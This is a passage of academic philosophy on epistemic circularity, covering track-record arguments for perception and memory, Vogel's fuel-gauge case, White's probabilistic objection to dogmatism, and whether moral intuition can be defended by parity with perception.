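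Fumerton's view gives less support to moral intuition. He objects to reliabilism because it would let us use perception to justify our trust in perception, and memory to justify our trust in memory, a circularity he calls "blatant, indeed pathetic". On his own account, a belief that doesn't rest on other beliefs is justified only if the person is directly aware of the fact that makes it true. In Transplant, that fact would have to be the wrongness of the operation, and a utilitarian who thinks the operation is right will deny that anyone is aware of such a fact.

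Wright (2004), in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?*, accepts something close to the strengthened principle. On his view, we can't get justification from perception unless we already have warrant to trust it. He escapes the problem of the criterion by denying that we need evidence for that trust. According to Pedersen's *Entitlements, good and bad*, the basic idea is that certain kinds of inquiry involve basic propositions we have warrant to trust unless we have sufficient reason to think them false. Wright calls this unearned warrant *entitlement*. He takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared such propositions to the hinges that have to stay put if a door is to turn, since we couldn't investigate anything without taking some things for granted.

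If Wright's account of entitlement extends to ethics, we could trust moral intuition without checking it, because moral inquiry can't start otherwise. But needing to rely on something is not evidence that it is accurate. A hiker with only one map has a good reason to use it, but the map may still be wrong. Duncan Pritchard makes this kind of objection to Wright's account as a whole, saying that it defends trust as practically sensible but gives no reason to think that what we trust is true. In *Entitlement and rationality*, Jenkins (2007) examines several arguments that entitlement can make it *epistemically* rational to accept something, and concludes that none works.

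Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement II*, answers objections and returns to an earlier model, Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction. Reichenbach argued, roughly, that induction will work if any method of prediction does, so we have nothing to lose by using it. To defend moral intuition this way, one would have to claim that intuition can find moral truths if any method can. Anyone who thinks we could establish a moral theory by its simplicity would deny that claim.

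### White's objection, with numbers

Roger White objects to the view that seemings justify by default. In *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006), he argues that seeming to have hands justifies you in believing that you have them only if you have independent justification for rejecting the alternatives on which you would still seem to have them, such as that somebody has replaced your hands with plastic replicas. "Dogmatism" is the usual name for Pryor's view that an experience can often justify a belief without such independent justification.

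The argument uses probabilities, and it carries over to ethics. Suppose Anna is about to consider an act, and thinks it as likely as not to be wrong. She expects it to seem wrong to her with probability 0.9 if it is wrong, and with probability 0.2 if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such acts, she would expect:

| | Seems wrong | Doesn't seem wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is wrong | 450 | 50 |
| Isn't wrong | 100 | 400 |

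A seeming misleads her if the act seems wrong but isn't. This happens with 100 acts in 1,000, so before she considers the act, the probability that she won't be misled in this way is 0.9.

Now she considers the act, and it seems wrong. This leaves the 550 acts in the first column, so

P(wrong, given that it seems wrong) = 450/550 ≈ 0.82

and

P(not misled, given that it seems wrong) = 1 − 100/550 ≈ 0.82

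Her confidence that the act is wrong has risen from 0.5 to 0.82, while her confidence that she isn't misled has fallen from 0.9 to 0.82. The two final figures match because, once the act seems wrong, she avoids being misled exactly when the act is wrong. The second figure fell because she is misled only in cases where the act seems wrong, so learning that it seems wrong rules out only cases in which she isn't misled.

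Critics of default justification draw two conclusions. The seeming can't be what justifies Anna in thinking she isn't misled, since it reduced that justification. And she can't end up more confident that the act is wrong than she already was that she wouldn't be misled. To end up 0.95 confident that the act is wrong, for instance, she would have to start out more than 0.95 confident that she wouldn't be misled. They infer that she needs justification for trusting the intuition before it can justify her belief, and that this justification has to come from another source.

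This is a good argument for prior trust, but a weaker one for calibration. The starting figure of 0.9 includes the 450 acts that don't seem wrong, so it doesn't measure how reliable Anna thinks her intuition is. Suppose she expected an act to seem wrong 1% of the time whether or not it was. She would then be 99.5% confident of not being misled, yet an act's seeming wrong would give her no evidence that it was wrong. The seeming is informative because she expects it with probability 0.9 if an act is wrong and only 0.2 if it isn't. Those two numbers are opinions about her intuition's reliability, but the calculation doesn't require her to have got them by checking. Wright could say that she has an unearned entitlement to them.

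### Replies to White

Nicholas Silins accepts White's result but denies that it hurts the default view. As Moretti explains in *The Bayesian Objection*, Silins's reply is that having justification for one belief may require having justification for another without resting on it. Anyone to whom it seems that this is a hand also has justification for believing that a hand is a hand, but that isn't what justifies her in believing that this is a hand. Likewise, whenever Anna's verdict is justified, she could also have justification for thinking that she isn't misled, without the verdict resting on it. Moretti finds this unsatisfying because it would require showing that we have default justification for rejecting every possible error, which is much harder than showing that we have it for "a hand is a hand".

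Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, point out that the objection also threatens some reliabilists, who also hold that we can learn from appearances without prior reason to trust them. They answer it with a theory of probability built on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every claim is either true or false. Jackson, in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, thinks the real issue is which beliefs have epistemic priority over which, and that White's version of the objection confuses this with the lottery puzzle of why we don't seem to know that a ticket will lose even when its chance of winning is tiny.

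Moretti's own reply is that White's calculation uses the wrong evidence. The calculation begins when a person learns *that it seems to her* that this is a hand. That fact fits the hypothesis that the object is a plastic replica, and so raises its probability. A defender of default justification thinks the evidence is the seeming itself, which represents the world as containing a hand and doesn't represent the person's own mind. Since a hand can't be a plastic replica, Moretti thinks the seeming supports the belief that the object isn't a replica.

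Moretti concedes a good deal, though, about people who reflect on how things look to them. In his example, a room contains two red tables and two white ones, and a hidden red light makes one of the white tables look red. Someone who knows this stands with her eyes shut in front of a table picked at random. She should be ¾ confident that it isn't the white table under the red light. When she opens her eyes and notices that the table looks red, her confidence should fall to ⅔, because three tables look red and only two of them are red. Moretti thinks her belief about how the table looks now overrides the look itself.

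This concession matters more for moral philosophy than for eyesight. People seldom stop to think about how a table looks, but a philosopher who cites as evidence against act utilitarianism the fact that the transplant seems wrong is thinking about how things seem. On Moretti's account, White's limit then applies, so the philosopher can be no more confident in the verdict than he already was that his intuition wouldn't mislead him.

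## Circular arguments for the reliability of perception and memory

The obvious way to judge a source's reliability is to infer it from how often the source has been right. Philosophers call this inference a track-record argument, and it is routine for thermometers and weather forecasters. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, tried to construct one for sense perception as a whole.

Suppose you look out of the kitchen window and come to believe that there is a goldfinch outside. Before Alston can record this as a success, he has to find out whether there was a goldfinch. The simplest way is to look for himself, but then he is trusting his eyes to check yours. A camera wouldn't help, because somebody has to look at the photographs, or at the readings of any machine that examines them.

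He then tries a more indirect approach. Astronomers used Newton's mechanics to work out that Neptune existed and where it was without having seen it. Perhaps ecologists could one day calculate that a goldfinch must have been at that window at that moment. But they would have needed observations to develop the theory and more observations of the neighborhood to apply it.

The argument from successful prediction is also circular, though it looks more promising because it doesn't require checking perceptual beliefs one at a time. People who rely on their senses can predict and control a good deal of what happens, and different observers mostly agree, which would be hard to explain if the senses were unreliable. But as with Irikefe's working machines, we need our senses to find out that a prediction came true or that other observers agree.

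Alston called a source *basic* if any otherwise cogent argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, but he didn't claim to have proved it. He hadn't ruled out that an argument for the reliability of perception might succeed without perceptual premises, as Descartes's argument in the *Meditations* was meant to.

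### Epistemic and logical circles

The track-record argument for perception has this form:

1. At one time, someone formed the perceptual belief that p₁, and p₁ was true.
2. At another time, someone formed the perceptual belief that p₂, and p₂ was true.
3. The list continues through a large and varied sample, in which, say, 97% of the beliefs were true.
4. So sense perception is reliable.

An argument is *logically* circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. "Perception is reliable, so perception is reliable" is valid, but nobody could learn anything from it. The track-record argument is not logically circular, because its premises are about things like goldfinches, and none of them is the claim that perception is reliable. But we rely on perception to accept those premises. If someone kept asking Alston why he believed p₁, he would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of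 perception. He calls this *epistemic* circularity. It depends on our situation as well as on the argument, since a creature that could find out about birds without senses could give the same argument without circularity.

### Checking a memory with a diary

Alston lists memory as a basic source without arguing for it, but an example shows why he might treat it as basic. Maria remembers having dinner with her sister on a Tuesday, but her diary says it was Wednesday. She would be sensible to believe the diary. The diary is a useful check because it could have matched her memory and didn't.

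But she trusts the diary because she remembers that she writes in it every night, that nobody else uses it, and that its entries have matched her receipts and train tickets whenever she has compared them. Without any memory, she couldn't tell whether the book was a diary or a novel. Her sister could vouch for it, but only by relying on her own memory.

A person can use eyesight to check a single memory. If she remembers leaving her keys on the hook, she can go into the hall and see whether they are there. But to turn a hundred such successes into a track record, she has to remember them, or write them down and remember what the list records.

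A person can better test her memory by checking one part at a time. She might test her memory of last year while relying only on her memory of the last few minutes. She could perhaps check every part this way eventually, but she can't check all of her memory at once without relying on some of it.

Alston makes the same point about beliefs in general. We can support any one of them as firmly as we want, but the support will rest on other beliefs that need support too. Someone who demands an argument for every premise, and for every premise of those arguments, will soon have to use the reliability of perception as a premise in her argument for the reliability of perception, and the argument then becomes logically circular.

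### How a circular argument could justify its conclusion

Alston concludes that the track-record argument, though circular, can justify a person in believing that perception is reliable.

For an argument to justify its conclusion, Alston holds, you must be justified in believing the premises, the premises must support the conclusion, and you must not have needed justification for the conclusion before you could have any for the premises. Circularity casts doubt only on the last condition. If seeing a goldfinch justified you in believing it was there only when you were already justified in thinking your eyes reliable, the argument would fail that condition. Alston, like reliabilists generally, denies that you need this prior justification. You rely on your eyes *in practice* when you accept the premises, but you can do that without yet being justified in believing that they are reliable. So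 you can be justified in believing the premises first and the conclusion afterwards.

Anyone who accepts the strengthened version of Cohen's principle will reject this. Alston replies with a regress. If a look can justify a belief only in combination with a justified belief that looks are reliable, then by the same reasoning that combination can justify only if we also have a justified belief that it is reliable, and so on without end. At some point a condition has to justify a belief simply by being met, and Alston thinks it would be arbitrary to allow this for a later condition but not for the first. His opponents therefore have to explain what is special about the later one.

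He also thinks that if the argument justified its conclusion before you noticed the circularity, it still does afterward, even if you lose confidence in it.

### The crystal ball

On Alston's account, the premises are justified only if perception is reliable. In a 1993 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that this is "to offer a stone instead of bread", because the same holds of crystal-ball gazing. If gazing is reliable, a gazer can use its record to show that it is. We ask whether a source is reliable in order to separate the sources we can trust from those we can't, and this conditional is true of both kinds. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, quote him making the same complaint in 2006.

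Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, argues that Alston should have gone further. Suppose ten people each trust a different source, and only four of the sources are reliable. Each person constructs a circular argument that her own source is reliable. The arguments look equally good to the people who give them, but six of the conclusions are false. Bondy concludes that forming beliefs by this kind of argument is an unreliable process, so even a reliabilist should deny that it justifies anyone, including the four who are right.

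Whether a circular argument counts as a reliable process depends on how we describe the process. "Arguing in a circle for whatever source one happens to trust" is unreliable, but "arguing in a circle for eyesight" gives the right answer every time, if eyesight is reliable. Hilary Kornblith, whom Bondy discusses, imagines someone who gives circular arguments only for reliable sources, because she is unconsciously sensitive to which ones those are. Bondy grants that her conclusions would be justified but attributes this to her sensitivity. Similarly, the hockey player Wayne Gretzky could play well with a bad stick, but that wouldn't make the stick good. This seems right, because if she can already pick out the reliable sources, the circular argument adds very little.

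### The fuel gauge and the dipstick

In Jonathan Vogel's best-known example, from 2000, a driver called Roxanne has an accurate fuel gauge but no evidence about whether it is accurate. She sees that it reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. She then notes that the reading matched the contents this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. If an accurate gauge can justify her beliefs about the tank, as reliabilists think, then each step looks legitimate. But it seems absurd that she could learn in this way that the gauge is reliable, and Vogel concludes that reliabilism is false.

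To see what has gone wrong, imagine that her gauge had been stuck at half:

| Fuel in the tank | Gauge reads | Roxanne believes | Gauge matches her belief | Gauge matches a dipstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Half | Half | Yes | No |
| Three-quarters | Half | Half | Yes | No |
| Half | Half | Half | Yes | Yes |
| One quarter | Half | Half | Yes | No |

Roxanne gives the stuck gauge four out of four, the same score she would give a perfect one. She compares its readings with beliefs she took from the gauge, so they match however much fuel is in the tank. Someone who checked with a dipstick would give it one out of four.

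The difference shows up in how confident she should be afterwards. Say she begins by thinking it as likely as not that the gauge works, and that a broken gauge would match an accurate dipstick on one day in four, by luck. Four matches in a row are certain if the gauge works and have a probability of (1/4)⁴, or 1/256, if it is broken. After four matches with the dipstick, then,

P(gauge works) = 1/(1 + 1/256) = 256/257 ≈ 0.996

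Matches with her own beliefs are certain either way, so her probability should still be 0.5 after four of them or four thousand.

Real drivers check their fuel gauges without thinking about it, much as they could with a dipstick. Bondy points out that the needle goes down as they drive and back up when they fill the tank. These checks are independent of the gauge in the sense that matters in Roxanne's case, although they all depend on eyesight.

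### Tests that nobody could fail

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, suggests that the trouble with Roxanne's procedure is that it could never have counted against the gauge. He calls an investigation of some claim *no-lose* if three things are true of the investigator:

1. She isn't justified in believing the claim beforehand.
2. She knows that she won't end up justified in believing that it is false.
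3. She knows that if it is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

He holds that, a few odd cases involving memory loss and the like aside, no correct theory of justification would allow such an investigation.

His own example is a king of England who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if he has had any, and by making up convincing ones if he hasn't. The king then spends an evening listening to tales of broken hearts. Even if every tale is true, it would be absurd for the king to think he had learned anything about the rumor, because he had arranged to hear such tales either way. Thomas Reid made a similar point about attempts to prove by reasoning that reason is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared them to asking a man whether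 he is honest.

Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it. Whatever process leads me to believe that I am conscious is surely reliable, he said, though it could never lead me to believe that I am not. Titelbaum answers that whenever I can investigate the question, I am already justified in believing that I am conscious, so the case fails his first condition for a no-lose investigation. For the same reason, a no-lose investigation of perception is impossible if, as Wright holds, we have an unearned entitlement to trust it. A reliabilist who accepts that we can extend justification by deduction cannot rule out such investigations in this way.

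### Self-support that could have failed

Whether the track-record argument for perception shares Roxanne's mistake depends on where the second half of each premise comes from. If a single look at the goldfinch supplies both the belief and its test, perception will always score 100%. Alston's imaginary score of 97% is possible only if some beliefs failed when checked against a second look, or someone else's.

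Alston (1992), in *The autonomy of religious experience*, develops this difference. Suppose a crystal-ball gazer announces that a war is coming, and checks this by looking at the ball again. Any source that doesn't contradict itself can pass such a test. Perception passes a harder one, because by relying on it people have learned to predict and control events, and have also found out how the senses work and why they are mostly accurate. Alston calls this *significant self-support*. He accepts that it is still epistemically circular, but thinks it strengthens the case for trusting perception, because a source could easily have lacked it. People might have reached for cups and found nothing there, or anatomists might have discovered that the eye had no connection to the brain.

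This is the most useful idea in the literature on circularity, but it has limits. A source can pass tests of this kind and still have a steady error that affects every output equally, like the thermometer that always reads three degrees high. Another difficulty is that someone who can choose the tests for a source may choose ones it can't fail. Alston used the idea to defend the view that people can perceive God, but he thought it unfair to expect successful predictions from religious experience, since believers don't find God to be predictable. He suggested that the right kind of support would be spiritual growth in people who have such experiences. He wrote that a basic practice of forming beliefs "grades its own examinations", because we use what we learn from the practice to decide which tests are appropriate. That is true of perception as well.

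Alston counts it against a source if its outputs persistently contradict each other or those of another source, especially a better-established one. Otherwise he would treat any socially established way of forming beliefs as innocent until proven guilty. He had also argued that it is practically rational to keep using such practices, since we have nothing better to replace them with. In *Reply to Critics*, Alston (1995) was inclined to drop that argument and said simply that we have to start with the ways of forming beliefs that we find ourselves committed to. We can remove contradictions from them and in extreme cases give one up, but we have nothing beyond them to appeal to.

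### Justifying a belief and persuading a doubter

Alston says that a circular argument for the reliability of perception can't rationally convince anyone who really denies that perception is reliable, because she would reject the premises too. It could still help someone who relies on her eyes all day and then, like Descartes, starts to wonder whether she has any good reason to trust them. She already accepts the reliability of perception in practice, and the argument gives her a reason to accept it explicitly.

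Lynch and Silva think that failing to persuade also causes trouble for the person giving the argument. In their example, Susan sees a lake and believes it is there. Sally has the same experience but believes that there is no lake and that she is in a computer simulation, although she gets by because she always acts as if the lake were real. Susan can give a track-record argument for her way of forming beliefs, but she realizes that Sally could give an equally good one for hers. Susan loses confidence and suspends judgment about whether perception is reliable, while still believing, on Alston's authority, that her argument justifies her in thinking it is. Lynch and Silva find it hard to blame her for suspending judgment, but they also think that nobody can blamelessly suspend judgment on a claim while believing they are justified in believing it. They take this as a reason to doubt that circular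 arguments justify anything during such a disagreement.

Michael Bergmann's distinction between benign and malignant circularity would explain why not. As Lynch and Silva report his view, a circular argument can justify its conclusion only if the person doesn't seriously doubt the source and has no reason to. In that case the circularity is benign, and otherwise it is malignant. For example, someone who learns that a drug in her coffee causes hallucinations can't reassure herself by looking around the room. Lynch and Silva object that Bergmann, like Alston, thinks people can have justified perceptual beliefs without believing that perception is reliable, so it is unclear why suspending that belief should do any harm. The drug example suggests an answer, since having a reason to doubt perception is different from having no opinion about its reliability.

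Bergmann's distinction works less well for Roxanne. If she investigated the gauge because she seriously doubted it, he can call her reasoning malignant. But she may never have doubted it, and just noticed one day how often the readings had matched the tank. Her circularity would then seem benign, even though she would have noticed the same thing with a stuck gauge.

Ernest Sosa tries to make room for circular reasoning by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* is true belief from a reliable source. *Reflective knowledge* also requires a coherent view of one's sources and why they are reliable. A birdwatcher might have animal knowledge of many goldfinches, infer from it that her eyes are reliable, and fit this conclusion together with everything else she believes. Her knowledge of the goldfinches then becomes reflective. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,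 Van Cleve makes the same objection to Sosa as to the coherentists, that the reasoning hasn't changed, and Cohen agrees. Their objection is strongest if the other beliefs were bound to fit, as Roxanne's list of matches was bound to fit her trust in the gauge. It is weaker in the birdwatcher's case, because what she knows about optics and the anatomy of the eye could have conflicted with her trust in her eyesight.

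## Whether moral intuition is in the same position as perception

If people can defend perception only by arguing in a circle, it seems unfair to hold the same failing against moral intuition. Philosophers call this the *parity reply*. The comparison behind it goes back at least to W. D. Ross, whom Bedke quotes in *Intuitionism in Ethics*. Ross wrote in 1930 that the moral beliefs of thoughtful and educated people are the data of ethics, "just as sense-perceptions are the data of ...".

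The reply has two premises and draws two conclusions from them:

1. Nobody can show that perception is reliable without relying on perception.
2. We are justified in trusting perception all the same.
3. So a source can deserve trust even though nobody can defend it without circularity.
4. So the lack of a non-circular defence is not enough, by itself, to discredit moral intuition.

According to Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, Ernest Sosa replied to Cummins in 1998 that we have no independent way of calibrating perception as a whole either, so Cummins's reasoning would lead to an untenable skepticism. David Sosa (2006), in *Scepticism about intuition*, doubts that skepticism about intuition is any more reasonable than skepticism about perception, memory or introspection. In a blog post, *Moral Knowledge*, Huemer says that people who want reasons for trusting intuitions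 before they rely on any appear to be rejecting foundationalism in general. Foundationalism is the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs.

### What the reply would establish

Anyone who accepts Alston's claim about perception and isn't a skeptic about the senses should probably accept this argument. But its conclusion is modest. Step 4 would still be true if "reading tea leaves" replaced "moral intuition", because the trouble with reading tea leaves isn't that it lacks a non-circular defence.

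We need a further premise to get from step 4 to permission to trust moral intuition. Huemer's principle would do, since it gives a person some justification for believing whatever seems true to her, unless she has a defeater. So would Alston's policy of trusting socially established ways of forming beliefs until they are shown to be unreliable. With either premise, the parity reply allows people to rely on their moral intuitions for now, but it still gives no reason to think that those intuitions are mostly true.

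Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, describes two people, Jeb and Matt, who each want to do the right thing. Jeb thinks over the facts and asks himself whether the act seems right, while Matt tosses a coin. Killoren argues that two popular arguments for thinking Jeb's method no better than Matt's both fail, but adds that this does little to vindicate Jeb. To vindicate him, we would need a good reason to think that his method is better than tossing a coin. The parity reply also removes an objection to Jeb's method without providing evidence that he does better than Matt.

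A critic of moral intuition can ask whether it has passed any test that it could have failed, rather than ask for a non-circular defence, which perception lacks too. Critics can point to three such tests that perception seems to have passed: the senses agree with one another, they help us to predict and control events, and scientists can explain how they work.

### Agreement between the senses

Weatherson replies to Ernest Sosa that the senses can check one another, while kinds of intuition apparently can't. A defender of parity between intuition and perception will repeat Irikefe's reply that nobody calibrated the other senses first.

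We have to use our senses to check our senses, but the check can still fail. Suppose someone puts one of six wooden shapes in front of you, chosen at random. You say which shape you see, then close your eyes and say which shape you feel. If your sense of touch had nothing to do with the shape on the table, the two answers would match about one time in six, and the chance of ten matches in a row would be (1/6)¹⁰, or about one in 60 million. Sight and touch do sometimes disagree, as when a stick half in water looks bent and feels straight. But even when they agree, we can't rule out a single cause that misleads both, such as a computer simulation that produces the look and feel of every shape.

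Moral intuition may be divisible after all. Bedke describes a dispute over whether moral intuitions are intellectual or emotional, and suggests that some could be of each kind. It can seem true, without stirring any feeling, that "better than" is transitive: if health is better than a cold, and a cold is better than pneumonia, then health is better than pneumonia. The wrongness of rape, by contrast, may strike people through their emotions. If these two kinds of intuition come from separate faculties, the faculties could in principle check each other.

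But sight and touch can check each other because we can learn the shape of the same block from either. Intellectual and emotional intuitions mostly concern different questions, and it is hard to imagine an emotion that would be evidence about whether "better than" works in the way just described. Both kinds may bear on a case like Transplant, where someone might feel horror at the operation and also find it obvious that five deaths are worse than one. But there they support opposite conclusions, and people disagree about which to trust.

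Moral intuitions can at least fail a test of consistency. In one of Killoren's cases, a runaway trolley will kill twenty people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the twenty is to push a football player off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people have the intuition that one must divert the trolley in the first case and must not push the player in the second. Plausibly, these verdicts can't both be right unless the cases differ in some way that matters morally. Philosophers have spent decades looking for such a difference without finding one that most of them accept, which is some evidence that none exists. But if none exists, then either one of the two intuitions is wrong or the verdicts can both be right without such a difference, so at least one attractive claim is false.

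In this respect, moral intuition is in a better position than Roxanne's reading of her fuel gauge, which could never have given her evidence that the gauge was wrong. But a person whose intuitions passed the test would learn only that they fit together.

Weatherson also notes that for thousands of years slavery seemed acceptable to many people. We might naturally say that moral intuition later corrected this mistake, much as touch corrects our mistake about the stick, but this history is weaker evidence that intuition is reliable than it might seem. We can confirm that the stick is straight by taking it out of the water and sliding it down a straight pipe, but people can confirm that slavery is wrong only by making further moral judgments. This is no reason to doubt that slavery is wrong.

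### Prediction and control

We use perception to find out whether a prediction came true, so the parity reply applies here too. But as Alston saw, perception could have failed this test. Someone with bad enough eyesight would keep knocking things over, however much she trusted her eyes.

Suppose the surgeon in Transplant refuses to operate because it seems wrong to her. The five patients die and the young man goes home, just as she expected. If refusing was wrong, nothing she sees or feels afterwards will be different. She may correctly predict that her colleagues will approve and that some of the patients' families will be angry. But for that she needs to know only what they think is wrong, and she could predict their reactions equally well if they were all mistaken.

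A defender of moral intuition can fairly object that moral judgments aren't forecasts. The absence of successful predictions is therefore no evidence against moral intuition, just as a thermometer's inability to measure the height of a room is no reason to distrust it. We can check a thermometer against ice and steam instead, but we still don't have the kind of evidence for moral intuition that we have for sight.

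### An explanation of how the source works

When you see an apple, the apple helps explain why you seem to see one. Scientists used their own senses to work out how this happens, but they could have found no connection between the apple and the experience. Their account could also have failed in practice, but it works when, for example, an optician uses it to choose a lens that sharpens a particular person's sight.

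A similar account of moral intuition would explain why the operation seems wrong partly by the fact that it *is* wrong. Philosophers who think that moral facts don't depend on our attitudes and have no effects can't easily give such an account. Bedke discusses Sharon Street's 2006 argument that we make many of our moral judgments because they were adaptive, rather than because they are true independently of us. If that is the whole explanation, moral intuition does badly on this kind of test. But philosophers still dispute what would make such an explanation a reason for doubt. Most have given up the idea that we can know only about things that affect us causally, partly because it would make mathematical knowledge hard to explain.

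Killoren's Fork Model is meant to connect intuitions with moral facts that have no effects. On this model, a person's recognition of certain ordinary facts produces her intuition, and those same facts make the intuition true. In Transplant, the ordinary facts might be that the young man has refused and that the operation would kill him. Recognizing these facts causes the operation to seem wrong, and the facts also make it wrong, so it is no accident that the intuition is true.

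But someone who would operate can use the model too. She can say that her intuition comes from recognizing that five people will live, and that this fact makes the operation right. We would already have to know which facts make acts right or wrong to decide which of the two people has described a real connection. Killoren claims only that moral intuitions *could* be a kind of perception, and the model seems to support that.

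John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau give a more ambitious account in their 2024 book, *The Moral Universe*. According to Bedke, they hold that we can grasp the essences of some kinds of act by intellect alone. For instance, we can grasp that protecting one's children from lethal danger is, by its nature, something there is strong moral reason to do. If we have this ability, it would explain how some moral intuitions amount to knowledge. But as Bedke notes about views of this sort, a person may be unable to tell by introspection whether she has grasped a moral truth or only seems to have. A person may also be unable to tell seeing from hallucinating, but we can investigate hallucinations by examining eyes, brains and drugs. It is unclear what we would examine to find out whether someone had grasped an essence.

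### A practice in good working order

The same three philosophers had already written the fullest recent defence of moral intuition by comparison with perception, *Trusting Moral Intuitions* (2020). They treat moral intuition as a *cognitive practice*, a category that also includes perception, memory, arithmetic and science. Their main claim is that people are warranted in relying on what such a practice delivers if the practice is in good working order and its results mostly fit together. Backes, Eklund and Michaelson, in *Should Moral Intuitionism Go Social?* (2023), quote the six conditions that are together enough for good working order. In plainer words, they are:

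1. Many members of the community have taken part in the practice over time.
2. Taking part has become second nature to them, and may be practically inescapable.
3. Serious and competent participants have sophisticated ways of evaluating the results and correcting some of the errors.
4. The practice helps them to succeed, or apparently succeed, in practical and theoretical projects. For instance, it may help them to make accurate predictions, control their surroundings or pursue socially meaningful ends.
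5. The results don't massively contradict one another, and they support one another.
6. The results fit in the same way with those of a wide range of other practices in working order.

Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that moral intuition meets all six conditions. This would improve on the bare parity reply by giving us a reason to trust moral intuition that doesn't extend to every source, since reading tea leaves presumably doesn't meet the conditions.

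Backes and colleagues doubt that any of the conditions gives us reason to expect moral truth. They object to the first two with the example of a scientist, Albert, who has invented a reliable way to identify strains of coronavirus. He has shared the method only with his lab, and everyone there, including Albert, has to work through a checklist to use it. The method seems no less trustworthy for being neither widespread nor second nature. The lab's members might even become careless if they stopped using the checklist.

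There is some reason to accept a social condition, though perhaps not this one. *Cooperative Intuitionism*, a paper on the role of dialogue in moral inquiry, gives as an example the principle that caring relationships matter morally in their own right. Philosophers neglected this principle for a long time, plausibly because few of them were women and women did much of the caring. If so, a wider group of people can notice moral claims that a narrower group would miss. But this is a reason to include people with different experiences, and even a very old, well-established practice can exclude half the population.

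The third condition looks more promising, since a check is meant to catch errors. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau describe five methods, but Backes and colleagues object that none of them connects moral intuitions with the truth. They compare two of the methods to astrology. We can make sure that people are in a good state to judge, but an astrologer's horoscopes are no more accurate when the astrologer is sober. We can learn from people whom the community admires for their moral character, but astrologers also have their admired experts. We can also ask whether an intuition implies something absurd or repugnant. If "absurd" means contradictory, though, this is a test of consistency, and if we find the implication morally repugnant, we are relying on another moral intuition.

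Of the six conditions, astrology would probably fail the fourth, because people can compare a horoscope with what happens, and the sixth, because it fits badly with astronomy and psychology. But we can detect the astrologer's mistakes only because she makes claims about things we can observe in other ways.

Under the fourth condition, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau list achievements of moral intuition that include loving relationships, the trust of other people and a greater capacity for sympathy. They also say it is hard to imagine making progress in moral philosophy without intuitions. Backes and colleagues answer that the practical successes needn't depend on having true moral beliefs. Philosophers have certainly made progress in working out which moral views are compatible with which others, but they could have done so even if the views were false.

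The remaining conditions concern fit, and here Backes and colleagues raise an old objection to coherence as a sign of truth, which is that a thoroughly immoral person or community could have perfectly consistent moral views. Their example is a slightly more consistent version of the men of Gilead, the state in Margaret Atwood's novel *The Handmaid's Tale*, which forces fertile women to bear children for powerful families.

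The objection doesn't need to assume that Gilead is immoral, which a defender might say we know only through the moral intuitions the objection is meant to cast doubt on. Suppose that our moral views and Gilead's are equally coherent, and that both communities have the same true beliefs about everything that isn't a moral question. The two sets of moral views contradict each other, so at least one community is badly wrong, but neither would discover this by checking for coherence. If two communities disagreed as sharply about where the walls were, one of them would discover its mistake by walking into them.

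Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could avoid the problem by saying that a practice can be trustworthy even if it isn't likely to get things right. Backes and colleagues consider this fairly radical and doubt that it is what the three have in mind.

They also question whether there is a separate practice of moral intuition to evaluate. Memory is a source of beliefs and arithmetic is a subject, but "moral intuition" means one source applied to one subject. Intuition in general has a poor record, since physics and biology went badly wrong while people relied mainly on it. Someone who trusts intuition only in ethics owes us an explanation of the difference, as would someone who distrusted perception in general but trusted it about color. Moral judgment in general includes a great deal of reasoning, so showing that it is trustworthy wouldn't vindicate intuition in particular.

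Even the comparison with color may count against moral intuition. People agree about colors mostly in the conditions for which human sight evolved, such as daylight. In other conditions they can disagree badly, as millions did in 2015 over a photograph of a dress. Backes and colleagues suggest that our sense of moral responsibility developed when actions had direct and visible effects on other people. Taking one more flight or eating one more hamburger almost certainly makes no difference to whether anyone is harmed, and people have conflicting intuitions about whether it is wrong. If the comparison is right, moral intuition might be trustworthy about hitting someone but not about climate change. This conclusion is much narrower than general skepticism, but it affects many of the questions on which people most want guidance.

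Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau replied in the same year. They stood by their claim that social factors improve the credentials of moral intuitions, and addressed the worries about reliability, about what counts as a single practice and about the conditions in which it works well. The worry about reliability seems the hardest to answer. An answer has to explain why a community like Gilead couldn't satisfy all six conditions, and it can't assume that our moral intuitions are more accurate than Gilead's.

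### Whether parity admits too much

Alston used the parity reply to defend religious experience. He called forming beliefs about God from apparent experiences of God "Christian mystical practice". According to Alvin Plantinga's *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alston admits he has no good non-circular argument that this practice is reliable, but says we have none for sense perception either. Plantinga sums this up by saying that the two are "in the same leaky epistemological boat", along with every other basic way of forming beliefs.

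If the parity reply works for moral intuition, it works equally well for Christian mystical practice. A moral philosopher who doesn't want to accept religious experience as evidence therefore needs to find a difference between the two. The six conditions don't provide an obvious one. Christians have formed beliefs this way for many centuries, they have methods for telling real experiences of God from false ones, and they can point to spiritual growth as an achievement. It isn't clear why it should matter that nearly everyone has moral intuitions while many people never seem to experience God, since Albert's method was no worse for being confined to his lab.

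A better objection is that people in different religions have experiences that lead them to incompatible beliefs, and Alston himself counts persistent contradiction against a source of belief. This gives us a reason to distrust religious experience without asking for a non-circular defence of it. But moral intuitions conflict too, so anyone who makes this objection must say how much conflict is enough to discredit a source.

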